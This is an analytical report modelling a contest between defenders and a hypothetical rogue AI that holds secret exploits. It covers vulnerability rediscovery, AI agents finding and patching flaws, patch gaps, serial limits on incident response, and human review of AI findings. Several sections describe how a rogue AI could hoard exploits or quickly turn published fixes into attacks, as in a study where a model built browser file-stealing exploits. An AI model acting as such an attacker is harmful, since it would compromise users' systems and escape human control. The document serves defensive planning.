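| Herr and colleagues, Chrome | 1,798 flaws | 10.8% |
| Herr and colleagues, Android | 352 flaws | 21.9% |
| Herr and colleagues, OpenSSL | 57 flaws | 3.4% |

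Collision rates mattered at the time because the US government has a process for deciding whether to tell software makers about flaws it finds or keep them secret for spying. According to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, if collisions are rare and flaws last a long time, officials acting in good faith would seldom vote to tell software makers. But based on the higher rates, Herr told CyberScoop, a security news site, that agencies should keep fewer flaws secret or review them more aggressively.

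Herr and colleagues corrected their first version because Google's automatic fuzzing system had filed some reports twice and some people had reported the same flaw more than once. Removing these duplicates cut the rediscovery rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points, to 10.8% and 14%.

Most of the remaining gap comes from what each study could observe. People have little reason to report a flaw again after the software maker publishes a fix, so Herr and colleagues could see collisions only in the short period before the fix. Ablon and Bogart followed flaws for years, but they could not see a collision if the other finder also kept quiet.

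The two groups also studied different searchers. Ablon and Bogart suggest that people who build exploits for private use look for different flaws, and use different methods, than people who report flaws. Fuzzing, for example, tends to find different flaws than an expert reading code does. Reporters who use the same tools should find the same flaws more often. Two teams found Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, within days of each other.

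The RAND measure is more relevant to a contest with a rogue AI because it compares an attacker's secret collection with what the public found. Herr and colleagues mostly compare people who were all helping the software maker. If a rogue AI held 20 exploits, public searching would remove about one of them in a year at the RAND rate and about four at the Android rate. Even then, the rogue would have about 16 left.

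Much more searching should raise the rate. For fuzzers, 100 times as much searching has the same effect as searching for 100 times as long. If that holds here, defenders who searched 100 times as hard as the public did in those years would do 14 years' worth of searching in 51 days and, by the RAND figures, remove 40% of the collection. This is only a rough guide, because programs changed a great deal over those 14 years and AI may not search the way earlier searchers did.

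Ablon and Bogart offer two explanations for a low rate of rediscovery. Flaws may be so dense that two searchers rarely come across the same one, or so hard to find that few people find any. Fixing one flaw does little good if many others are nearby, but much more if flaws are rare and hard to find.

### What AI agents find with a bigger budget

CyberGym-E2E tests whether AI agents can find a vulnerability in a real program, write an input that proves it, and fix it. Shi and colleagues built it from 920 past vulnerabilities in 139 open-source projects, most of them large. The agent gets the code and the tools to build it, but no hint about where the flaw is. It succeeds if its input crashes the program, its patch stops the crash, and the program still passes its developers' tests.

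On the first 615 tasks, Shi and colleagues varied how much an agent could spend. All the agents had a time limit of 90 minutes. The share of tasks that each model completed was:

| Model | $1 per task | $2 | $5 | $10 | No spending limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.7% | 11.9% | 17.4% | 22.6% | not tested |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 4.4% | 8.1% | 14.5% | 20.7% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.0% | 5.5% | 10.4% | 10.6% | not tested |
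| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.4% | 2.0% | 11.0% | 19.2% | 34.1% |

Shi and colleagues describe these as diminishing returns, which is true per dollar. Gemini 3 Pro gained about seven points from its second dollar but only about one point per dollar between $5 and $10. Each doubling of the budget, however, added between four and seven points for Gemini 3 Pro and between four and six for GPT-5.2-Codex, which is roughly the pattern Böhme and Falk found for fuzzers.

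Two of the models depart from it in opposite directions. Sonnet 4.5 gained almost nothing after $5, as antirez's saturation argument predicts for a weaker model. Opus 4.5 costs more per token, so small budgets cut off many of its runs early. When Shi and colleagues removed its spending limit, its score rose from 23.2% at 60 minutes to 34.1% at 90, a bigger gain than in the previous half hour, and it had not levelled off when time ran out.

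Newer models did far better on the full set of tasks. GPT-5.4 completed 65.9% with a $10 budget, and Opus 4.6 completed 37.9% with $10 and 62.6% with no spending limit. Using a better model can help as much as doubling the budget several times.

Running the same agent again was much less useful. Tasks that failed once overwhelmingly failed again, because the agent tended to repeat its mistakes. When Shi and colleagues gave the agents a summary of the first attempt and an explanation of why it had failed, one more try raised Opus 4.5 from 34.1% to 41.2% and Sonnet 4.5 from 10.6% to 15.4%.

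This fits the bounty data. A fresh start by the same searcher adds little unless something pushes it toward a new approach. However, the guidance came from a test that could check the agent's work. A defender searching unfamiliar code can tell whether a program crashed, but nobody can say which flaw the agent should have looked for.

CyberGym-E2E also gives a hint about collisions. An agent could pass by finding any flaw in the program, and Shi and colleagues checked whether its patch also removed the flaw that OSS-Fuzz had recorded. Depending on the model, the patch did so in 22% to 47% of successful runs. In the rest, the agent had usually found a different flaw.

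This suggests that the programs contained many flaws, the less reassuring of Ablon and Bogart's two explanations. But the test is weak evidence about a full search, because each agent could stop after one find. The programs were also old versions, so developers may have fixed many of the other flaws since. And the test covers only memory errors in C and C++ programs, the kind of flaw that is easiest to confirm automatically.

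### Is the supply running out?

More than 100,000 vulnerabilities had been published in 2026 by mid-November. Anthropic's Mythos model, whose early release was called Project Glasswing, had found 479 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most servers, by June, according to a newspaper report cited in WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026*. Microsoft's monthly updates covered 169 vulnerabilities in April, 118 in May, 571 in June and 622 in July. Only 208 of the June vulnerabilities were in Microsoft's own products.

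Schneier's *AI Vulnerability Finding* (2026) quotes a social media comment that 3% of all critical bugs ever recorded had been found in the previous month. That is one person's estimate, but official counts were also rising quickly. Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) adds that AI is changing both the kinds of vulnerabilities people discover and the pace of discovery.

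Better methods explain part of the rise. WeLiveSecurity, the news site of the security company ESET, reports that Yan Shoshitaishvili and students at Arizona State University used older GPT models to look for flaws in the Linux kernel and at first found about 300. They thought Mythos had done better because of how its work was organized, so they gave their models similar workflows and found about 600. After training the models on the properties of past vulnerabilities, they found about 1,000, more than twice as many as Mythos. The workflows may also have used more compute, but the team didn't need a newer generation of model.

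By November, people close to the problem disagreed about what would come next. According to Hendrix and Faler, Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, saw signs that the surge in patches prompted by AI had peaked. The same week, Jason Clinton, a senior security official at Anthropic, warned that a "tsunami" of vulnerabilities was still a few months away.

WeLiveSecurity argues that discoveries of new flaws could eventually peak. The amount of old software is huge but finite, so AI could finish searching it, after which only better models would find new flaws. Developers would also use the same models to remove flaws from new programs before releasing them. The article notes that this optimism may be misplaced.

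Reports of new flaws could fall even while flaws remain. The people who handle reports may run out of time, as the Arizona team did when it found flaws faster than it could write them up. Searchers can also run out of ideas. Ozment's *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* examined whether the supply of vulnerabilities in OpenBSD was shrinking. A later analysis with more data confirmed that it was, though more slowly than Ozment had first predicted. Yet the flaw that Mythos found in OpenBSD in 2026 was already in the code during both analyses.

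On this evidence, AI search in late 2026 was still in an early phase, when more searching finds many new flaws. The strongest model in the November test on the Windows kernel was still finding dozens of new bugs with its third budget, and a change of method more than tripled the Arizona team's total. A weaker model with a fixed method can stop finding new bugs in a program, but each improvement in models or methods has so far uncovered more. This favors whichever side gets the improvement first, and defenders who have searched a program thoroughly may have to search it again when a better model comes out.

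Better data could settle how many flaws are left to find. The simplest test would be to keep doubling the budget while using the same model, method and version of the program. If each doubling adds about as many new flaws as the one before, the search is not close to running out. If the number drops toward zero, that model has found nearly all it can.

Comparing two independent searches would give an estimate of the total number of flaws. Suppose one team finds 200 flaws in a program, another finds 100, and 50 are on both lists. The first team found half of the second team's flaws, so it probably found about half of all the flaws, and the program has around 400. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. The estimate is too low if both teams use the same model, because they will find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones.

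The age of newly reported flaws would also help show how many are left. If most were in code written in the past year, searchers would probably have found much of what was in older code, whereas a steady supply of decades-old flaws would mean that many remained.

Researchers can also plant flaws in a program and see how many a search misses. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, did this in its AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for automated systems that find and fix flaws. In the August 2025 final, the teams' systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Planted flaws are useful because the organizers know the full number, but they may be easier to find than natural ones, which other people have already missed for years.

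## How much defensive work must be done in sequence

Many AI workers can search for flaws at once, but the work that follows is harder to divide. Defenders have to fix each flaw, install the fix on the affected machines, and trace and remove any intruder who got in before then. Many of these steps can't start until the previous one is finished, and adding workers doesn't shorten that wait.

### Amdahl's law

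Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, argued in 1967 that computers with many processors would speed up programs less than buyers expected, because almost every program has some steps that must run in sequence. Amdahl's law gives the maximum speedup that extra workers can bring to a job.

Suppose one worker can finish the job in a day. Let p be the share of the work that workers can divide among themselves. The rest, 1 − p, is the serial fraction. If N is the number of workers (in this formula, not the multiple of defensive work needed to win), they get through the divisible part in p/N of a day. The serial part still takes 1 − p of a day however many of them there are. The whole job takes (1 − p) + p/N days, and dividing the original one day by this gives the speedup:

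S(N) = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

As N grows, p/N shrinks toward zero and the speedup approaches 1/(1 − p). A job that is 5% serial can never run more than 20 times as fast as it would with one worker.

| Serial fraction | Speedup from 1,000 instances | Speedup from 100,000 instances | Larger divided by smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 5% | 19.6 | 20.0 | 1.02 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 990 | 1.98 |
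| 0.001% | 990 | 50,000 | 50.5 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 100 |

The last column is M, the factor by which the defenders' extra compute multiplies the work they get done. If 5% of the work must be done in sequence, a hundred times as many instances finish the job 2% faster. To keep even half of their hundredfold lead, the defenders need a serial fraction of about one part in 100,000, or less than a second of a day's work. The formula also overstates M, because it assumes that the instances divide the remaining work perfectly and lose no time communicating.

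### Gustafson's reply

In 1988 John Gustafson and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories ran three physics simulations on a computer with 1,024 processors. The serial fractions were between 0.4% and 0.8%. They measured speedups above 1,000, whereas Amdahl's law would allow about 200 at best with those fractions.

They had made the simulations bigger as they added processors. Gustafson's point was that people who get a larger machine rarely use it to finish the old job sooner. They take on a larger job and wait about as long as before. If the team spends a share p of its time on divisible work, one worker would need this many times as long to do everything the team did:

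(1 − p) + p × N

If serial work takes 5% of the time, 1,000 instances do 950 times as much as one instance and 100,000 do 95,000 times as much, so the defenders keep their full hundredfold lead.

The two formulas are consistent. Amdahl's law covers how much sooner a larger team finishes one job, and Gustafson's covers how much more it does in a fixed time. Gustafson's law fits much defensive work, such as reading the logs of thousands of networks, searching thousands of programs and writing patches for a long backlog of known flaws. Each of these is a collection of separate jobs, so a new worker can always take on another one.

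Defensive work becomes sequential in an emergency. Fixing a flaw that attackers already know about, or responding to an intruder already inside a network, is a single urgent job. A 100-to-1 lead in headcount therefore helps more before an attack than during one.

### One fix from start to finish

The table follows one urgent fix for a widely used program that is released weekly. The hours are invented, except for the release wait, which is half the weekly cycle.

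| Step | Parallel or serial | One instance | 1,000 instances | 100,000 instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the patch | Mostly serial | 4 hours | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| Test it | Parallel, down to the longest single test | 200 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Release it | Serial | 84 hours | 84 hours | 84 hours |
| Install it on a few machines, watch them, then do the rest | Serial by choice | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
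| Restart | Parallel across separate machines, serial for servers that take turns | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Total | | 313 hours | 115 hours | 115 hours |

A thousand instances cut the time by almost two thirds, and all of that reduction comes from testing. Adding another 99,000 saves no more time. Several instances could each write a patch and keep the best one, which might improve the patch without making it arrive sooner.

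Installation could be the most parallel step, because each machine can install a patch without waiting for the others. But careful operators do it in sequence, updating a few machines first and watching for trouble, because a bad patch on every machine at once would be a disaster. Servers that back each other up also can't all restart at the same time.

In practice, installing a fix often takes far longer than a day. Verizon's 2025 *Data Breach Investigations Report* examined flaws that attackers were exploiting in network-edge devices, such as firewalls. Owners fully fixed only about 54% of them over the year, and the median fix took 32 days.

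### How fast attackers can use a published fix

In October 2026 Epoch AI measured how much time attackers need once a fix is visible. Mozilla puts security fixes into Firefox's public source code before it ships the version containing them. Mozilla describes these fixes as ordinary improvements, as Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits*. Anyone who recognizes one as a security fix learns where the flaw is while users are still running the old version.

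In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave this task to GLM 5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download. The model had only a few simple tools and the information that was public on the day of each Firefox release. It was first told to look for fixes that had not yet shipped, and then it worked alone. It had to build a web page that would steal a file from the computer of anyone who opened it.

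The attacks succeeded against all six versions that Mozilla released between September 17 and October 26. Each attack cost about $1,000 in compute. The researchers allowed up to 48 hours per attempt, and the fastest success took 12. Their whole project cost more than $100,000, most of which a second attacker wouldn't have to spend.

To attack the most recent versions, the model needed an unpublished flaw as well as the unshipped fix. Cornelißen says it found the same flaw in every attempt. Epoch AI reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in its October 27 release. Similar attacks on Google's Chrome browser failed after about $100,000 of compute, but Ament and colleagues don't take this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe. They also make no claim about whether open models favor attackers overall.

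The result matters for headcount because the patch gap is almost entirely waiting. Both browsers now ship updates every week, and having 100,000 free instances would not let the defenders shorten that cycle. If a fix appears in public at a random point in the cycle and ships with the next release, an attacker who needs 48 hours will be ready first 5 times out of 7. One who needs 12 hours will be ready first 13 times out of 14. Users then have to install the update.

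The delay between publishing a fix and delivering it to users also weakens the idea, from the proof-of-work picture of security, that whoever finds a flaw first wins. During that delay, which can last days, the rogue can learn of the flaw from the published fix without searching for it. More defensive searching then gives the rogue more fixes to study, at least in projects that publish their code early.

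Keeping the code secret delays the attacker by days, but only until the update ships, because Anthropic has shown that Mythos can work out from a Windows update what the update fixed.

Updates for other software are slower than for browsers. Bogaart and colleagues note that phone operating systems and router firmware also have patch gaps, and that their updates often take weeks or months. Attackers may also start very quickly. Cornelißen mentions a security fix for the programming language OCaml that somebody scanned ten minutes after a maintainer submitted it. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026), the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy has argued that keeping a flaw quiet until a fix is ready now protects open-source projects much less, and that they need to patch and release faster.

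### What happens when defenders rush the tests

Testing less is the obvious way to shorten the sequence, but it seems to have harmed some organizations in November 2026.

*Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Microsoft's October update fixed about 1,400 flaws, up from about 170 a year earlier. Yuval Itzchakov, a security executive, says in *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (The Straits Times, 2026) that emergency patches now go into core systems within hours, often without full testing. These patches change parts of the system that everything else depends on.

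A week of outages followed at Microsoft, Apple, several large banks, the US air traffic system and the National Security Agency (NSA). Stanciuc relays a report, based on three unnamed people, that bank executives and the NSA told members of Congress that rushed fixes for AI-found flaws had caused the outages. *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team also linked botched patches to the NSA and bank outages.

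Patching probably doesn't explain all of the week's outages. According to ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026), the air traffic stop began with work to replace copper wire with fiber-optic cable, which flooded an older system with data. Chase blamed a "software bug" and Apple blamed an internal update. The data scientist Vasant Dhar told ABC News that nobody had fully explained the outages. Whittaker (2026), in *Outages keep piling up. Or are we just noticing them more?*, blames decades of neglected maintenance. Old, poorly maintained systems are also the most likely to break when patched in a hurry, so neglect and hurried patching may together have caused some of the outages.

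More workers could not easily have prevented this. Bank of America had 3,000 staff and the 1,000 contractors patching what Mythos found, and it still had outages that week. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that there are too many updates to test fully in the time available, while attackers can exploit any flaw that is already public. Extra AI instances can run more tests at once, but they need a copy of the bank's systems, and one that behaves like the original is hard to build. Some faults appear only under a normal day's load, so testing for them takes a day.

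Patches can also interfere with one another. A batch of 1,400 contains about 980,000 possible pairs. Testing each patch alone would miss a conflict between two of them, and testing them all together would reveal a failure without identifying the pair that caused it. A large AI workforce could speed up this work a great deal by trying many combinations on many copies of the system, but the testing would still have to happen before installation.

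Steinhauer compares the outages to closing a bridge to repair a crack, which is annoying but better than a collapse, and he expects the number of patches to peak and then fall. A rogue AI would make the tradeoff between testing and speed harsher. If it could turn a published fix into an attack within a day, defenders would have to either leave machines exposed while they tested the fix or skip tests and risk causing an outage themselves.

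### One intrusion from alarm to eviction

Removing an intruder takes four steps, and they split very differently.

Detection is mostly parallel. Instances can divide up the logs by machine, hour or type of event, so a hundred times as many instances can read a hundred times as many logs. The one serial part is waiting for an intruder to do something visible. Detection was slow before AI did much of the reading. *M-Trends 2025*, a report by the security company Mandiant, found that intruders in the cases it investigated in 2024 had been inside for a median of 11 days before anyone detected them. Another security company, CrowdStrike, found that criminals took an average of 48 minutes that year to move from the first machine they entered to another.

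Tracing is the most sequential step, because investigators find each machine on the trail by examining the one before it. If the trail covers 12 machines and each takes 20 minutes, the trace takes four hours, no matter how many investigators there are. Faster reading shortens the trace, and this was part of what Hugging Face gained from its AI agents.

A very large workforce could avoid following the trail one machine at a time by inspecting every machine on the network at once. On a network of 5,000 machines, 100,000 instances come to 20 per machine, and they could inspect all the machines in the time the trail-follower needs for one. This wastes almost all of the labor, but that doesn't matter much to defenders with labor to spare. It works when an intruder leaves marks that look suspicious on their own, such as an unknown program. It works less well when the intruder logged in with a valid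 password, because that login looks normal until somebody knows the password was stolen.

Containment means cutting off the affected machines and accounts. Each cut takes seconds, and the defenders can make all of them at once. They generally should, because an intruder who loses one machine knows that somebody is watching and may hide elsewhere or start doing damage. Containment therefore has to wait until the defenders have nearly finished tracing the intrusion, though acting earlier is sometimes right, for instance when the intruder is already destroying data.

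When defenders evict an intruder, any number of AI instances can rebuild machines at the same time, but they have to start with the machines that manage passwords, since new passwords are useless if the intruder can read them too. Some steps also require waiting. Many companies run their logins on Microsoft's Active Directory, and after a complete takeover its administrators have to change one master password twice. Microsoft advises leaving at least ten hours between the two changes, so that login tickets issued under the old password expire.

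The attacker's work is serial too. GLM 5.3 built its Firefox attacks by trying something, working out why it crashed and trying something else. A rogue with 1,000 instances couldn't finish one such attack 1,000 times as fast. But it could have each instance work on a different program's fixes, and so get more done in the same time, as Gustafson's law describes.

### When AI workers get in one another's way

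After managing the development of a large operating system at IBM in the 1960s, Fred Brooks wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." Newcomers have to learn the project from people who would otherwise be working on it. Everyone also has to keep up with everyone else's work, and n workers form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Going from 1,000 instances to 100,000 therefore raises the number of pairs from about 500,000 to about 5 billion.

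AI instances have only part of this problem. A new instance can read the same notes as the others in seconds, and nobody has to stop work to train it. But the instances still have to avoid interfering with each other's work.

Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, had teams of 1 to 32 AI agents build web applications such as an online shop. Tokens per agent fell until the team reached about eight agents and then rose, while total tokens rose throughout. This is only weak support for Brooks, because token counts don't measure how good the applications were or how long they took. Tokens per agent might have fallen just because each agent had less to do.

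Wu and colleagues reduce communication by using a coordinator that hands out tasks, passes on results and lets the specialists talk to each other only when a task requires it. In the simplest version of such a team, 100,000 instances need just under 100,000 links, instead of the 5 billion needed to link every pair. Quality and token use were about the same as with other ways of organizing a team, but the work took longer. Instances have to wait for a single coordinator, which adds to the serial fraction.

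*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Google researchers, is a better test of when teams help. It compared one agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using nine models and 260 combinations in all. Every team got the same total computation as the single agent.

| Type of task | Best team compared with one agent | Worst team compared with one agent |
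|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Repairing software | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

The financial questions were easy to split, so one agent could read company filings while another followed the news and a third looked at operations. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depended on the one before. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the wall. A team gave the lookup to one agent, an inventory check to another and the crafting to a third, then spent its budget on messages about steps that were hardly necessary. Across all six sets, the average gain from using a team was about zero.

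Kim and colleagues also found that teams of agents tended to stop helping once a single agent could do about 45% of the tasks. That may be why teams didn't help with software repair. Models have become much better since, which suggests that single agents now pass this threshold on more kinds of work.

The losses probably overstate the problem for defenders. With a fixed total budget, each agent in a team of four has less compute than an agent working alone, but defenders with spare chips could give each member a full budget. The teams also had at most four members, so the study doesn't show what happens with thousands. It does show that adding agents to a chain of steps can make the result worse. Amdahl's law doesn't allow for this, because in its formula an extra worker never does harm.

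Anthropic ran into the problem when 16 copies of Claude wrote a C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions a computer can run. Nicholas Carlini described the experiment in February 2026. The copies shared one codebase and had no coordinator, and each claimed a task by putting a note in a common folder. They wrote 100,000 lines in two weeks, using about $20,000 of compute.

Working in parallel went well at first, because there were hundreds of failing tests and each agent could take a different one. Then the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, which is a single huge job. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' changes, so sixteen agents did no better than one.

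Carlini got the copies of Claude making progress again by having an existing, reliable compiler handle most of the kernel's files and Claude's compiler handle a random few. If the resulting kernel failed, the fault was in how Claude's compiler had handled those few files. Different copies could then work on different bugs in different files.

A clever way of dividing a job can sometimes lower its serial fraction, though in this case that took a trustworthy compiler to compare against. Defenders who keep a clean copy of every system could do something similar after a break-in by comparing every machine with its copy at the same time, instead of following the intruder's trail. But many defenders don't have clean copies, and a rogue AI would have reason to tamper with any that exist.

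### Making the serial steps shorter

The best reply to Amdahl's law is that AI could speed up the serial steps too. A job that is 5% serial can be sped up at most 20-fold, and going from 1,000 workers to 100,000 raises the speedup only from 19.6 to 20.0. If AI makes the serial part run ten times as fast, the limit rises to 200-fold.

Defenders could shorten each step of the fix. Testing already runs well in parallel, and AI can write tests that nobody had time to write before. Better sorting would help too, because most patches aren't urgent. By mid-November, attackers had used 1,363 of the 100,000 flaws made public in 2026, according to figures from the security firm VulnCheck reported by The Straits Times. If defenders could pick those out in advance, about 99% of patches could go through full testing at a normal pace. But nobody can predict exactly which flaws attackers will use, and attackers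 could use more of them if exploits become easier to make.

Defenders can sometimes patch software without restarting it. Since 2015, Linux has been able to replace faulty parts of its kernel while running, although this doesn't work for every kind of change. Microsoft sells a similar service for its server software that reduces planned restarts from twelve a year to four.

The defenders in the example could save the most time on the release. Ament and colleagues advise developers to keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, to move them from test versions to users faster, and to avoid publishing several fixes at once that an attacker could combine. If the developers in the example kept the patch private and released it as soon as it passed its tests, they would save 84 of the 115 hours. The time between the fix becoming visible and the last machine restarting would fall from 109 hours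 to 25. GLM 5.3 took 12 to 48 hours to build its attacks, so the defenders would finish before some attacks were ready, but not all.

Nearly all of the remaining 25 hours goes to watching the first machines for trouble. Skipping that monitoring would almost close the gap, but it would risk more weeks like the one in November. Someone usually has to approve each stage as well, and the example allows no time for that.

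Faster inference would barely shorten the defenders' work. At 2.5 times the normal speed, the fastest that companies were selling in mid-2026 without switching to a weaker model, the four hours of writing would shrink to about an hour and a half, and the whole fix would take 113 hours instead of 115. An attacker's chain of steps involves far less waiting. If the model spent most of the fastest Firefox attack reading and writing, the same speedup would cut the attack from 12 hours to about 5.

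## How human review limits the AI labor defenders can use

Some defensive work, such as watching a new patch for trouble, takes a fixed time that extra AI workers can't shorten. Other work can't continue until a person has looked at it. Defenders can increase their review capacity, the number of AI findings or actions that people can check in a given time, by hiring more reviewers. But hiring and training a thousand reviewers takes much longer than starting another thousand AI instances, which takes minutes.

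### Why people check AI work

AI models make mistakes. As part of Project Glasswing, Anthropic uses its models to search open-source software and pays six outside security firms to check what they find. According to Anthropic's public dashboard (2026), the firms had reviewed 6,376 findings by November 2 and confirmed 6,009, so about 6% were wrong.

The models are worse at judging how severe a flaw is. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) looked at flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

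Acting on a wrong finding can also do damage. One AI report to curl, a tool that billions of devices use to transfer data, recommended replacing correct code with code that would have created the flaw the report described.

Legal responsibility is another reason for human review. A bank answers to its regulators for its software, regardless of who or what wrote the latest patch, so its managers want a named person to approve each change. Maintainers also need to trust the organizations that send them patches, because a bad patch they accept reaches everyone who uses the program. In *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, Anthropic says it aims to send maintainers reports that people have reviewed, at a pace the maintainers can handle.

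### A two-stage model

AI instances produce findings, and then people check them. The number that gets through both stages in a day is:

checked findings = the smaller of (instances × findings per instance) and (reviewers × checks per reviewer)

Suppose the defenders run 100,000 instances that each report one finding a day, and 2,000 reviewers each check ten findings a day, or one every 48 minutes over eight hours. The reviewers can check only 20,000 of the 100,000 findings, so the defenders would get just as much done with 20,000 instances.

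With only as much compute as the rogue, the defenders would run 1,000 instances and get 1,000 findings checked a day. M, the factor by which the extra compute multiplies the work done, is therefore 20 instead of 100. The 80,000 findings left unchecked each day join a queue. After 30 days the queue holds 2.4 million, and the reviewers would need 120 days to clear it even if the instances stopped producing new findings.

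Checking findings faster helps as much as adding reviewers. If clearer reports cut each check to 12 minutes, the same 2,000 people could review 80,000 findings a day.

### Checking only some of the findings

Defenders can also accept most findings unchecked. If reviewers check one finding in ten, they could clear 200,000 findings a day, and only the AI instances would limit output.

Suppose 6% of the findings are wrong, as in Glasswing, and that reviewers catch every error they look at:

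| Share of findings that people check | Findings the reviewers could clear per day | Findings cleared per day | Wrong findings that get through per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20,000 | 20,000 | 0 |
| One in five | 100,000 | 100,000 | 4,800 |
| One in ten | 200,000 | 100,000 | 5,400 |
| None | No limit | 100,000 | 6,000 |

The harm from 5,400 errors a day depends on what defenders do with the findings. If each error wastes an hour of a programmer's time, the defenders are still far ahead. If the findings are patches that install automatically, and one bad patch in a thousand takes down something important, the patches would cause about five outages a day.

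Reviewing a sample of the AI's findings shows how often the AI is wrong but can easily miss a rare disaster. With 10,000 checks a day, reviewers would notice within a day if the error rate rose from 6% to 7%. But if one finding in 100,000 would wreck a hospital's records, a one-in-ten sample has a 10% chance of including it.

Defenders could check the riskiest findings first instead of choosing at random, if they could identify them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update (May 2026) reports that Mythos had rated 27% of its open-source findings high or critical. In the running example, that would be 27,000 findings a day, still more than the reviewers can check. People confirmed that rating for only 62% of the ones they assessed, so much of the extra attention would go to minor flaws.

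### False alarms when intrusions are rare

Monitoring also produces a queue of findings for people to review, and a smaller share of them are good. The computer scientist Stefan Axelsson pointed out in 1999 that when intrusions are rare, even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms.

Suppose each of the 100,000 instances examines 100 logins a day, 10 million in all, and one login in 100,000 belongs to an intruder. The detector flags 99% of the intruders' logins and only 1% of the harmless ones. Each day it produces:

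- real alarms: 100 × 99% = 99
- false alarms: 9,999,900 × 1% = 99,999

About one alarm in 1,000 is real. The 2,000 reviewers can check 20,000 alarms, so if they choose at random they will find about 20 of the 99 intrusions.

Running more monitors doesn't help the reviewers find more intrusions. If ten times as many instances watch ten times as many logins, real and false alarms both increase tenfold, but the reviewers still find about 20 intrusions a day. If the rogue makes the same number of attempts as before, the extra logins are all harmless and the reviewers will find fewer intrusions.

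The detector has to raise fewer false alarms. Cutting its false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would leave about 10,000 false alarms, and the reviewers could check every alarm with time to spare. It helps to consider warnings together, and Hugging Face's model spotted the July break-in by combining several. An odd login followed by a new program and a large transfer of data is much stronger evidence than an odd login alone, which is weak evidence.

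### How many of Glasswing's findings have been fixed

Glasswing has a real queue of this kind. Anthropic calls each unreviewed result a candidate, and three of its public updates in 2026 gave these totals:

| Date | Candidates | Patched | Patched as a share of candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 22 | 23,019 | 97 | 0.4% |
| August 26 | 26,153 | 421 | 1.6% |
| November 2 | 37,966 | 629 | 1.7% |

Most candidates never reached a maintainer, so these shares understate how often maintainers act. The May dashboard, quoted in a message on the mailing-list site Openwall (2026), counted 1,596 reports to maintainers, who had patched 6% of them. By November they had patched 12% of 5,087 reports.

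The outside firms had reviewed 5,008 candidates by August 26, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). That was 1,368 more than 68 days earlier, or about 20 reviews a day, while the models added about 174 candidates a day. In November, about 28,000 candidates had been neither reviewed nor sent straight to maintainers. Reviewing them all at 20 a day would take nearly four years, though duplicates would shorten this.

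Anthropic said in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), published in October, that it remained "bottlenecked on our human capacity". To ease this, its OSS Scanner sends unreviewed AI findings to projects that ask for them. By November, 3,225 reports had gone straight from Anthropic to maintainers, compared with 1,862 through the firms. This removes the queue at Anthropic by moving the checking to the maintainers.

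In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Two were harmless: maintainers were still early in the usual 90-day period for fixing a flaw, and some fix flaws without announcing it. The third was that maintainers were already overloaded. The 90-day period explained less by November, although more than two thirds of the reports had gone out since May.

Critics doubt Anthropic's numbers. Anthropic also publishes a ledger that lists each finding, and VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) points out that the ledger marked only 217 as fixed in November, 15 more than in September. The dashboard added 208 patches over the same period. Schneier wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that there was "something fishy" about the data and objected that Anthropic would not release details.

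Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own. The ledger's roughly 1,650 duplicates therefore suggest that copies of one model keep finding the same flaws. Someone had to sort out the duplicates, so part of the extra AI labor only made more work for reviewers. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, also takes the duplicates as a sign that other people found the flaws while the reports were waiting, but the definition doesn't support that reading. Garrity has firmer evidence that delay matters, because 18 of the flaws in the ledger had patches before Anthropic reported them.

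Owners who fix their own code move much faster. Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Companies using one of its security tools patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks in the spring. Many of these problems may have been minor, so the totals aren't directly comparable with the 629 open-source patches. Still, Anthropic says the companies were fast largely because they were fixing their own code and didn't have to persuade a volunteer in another organization.

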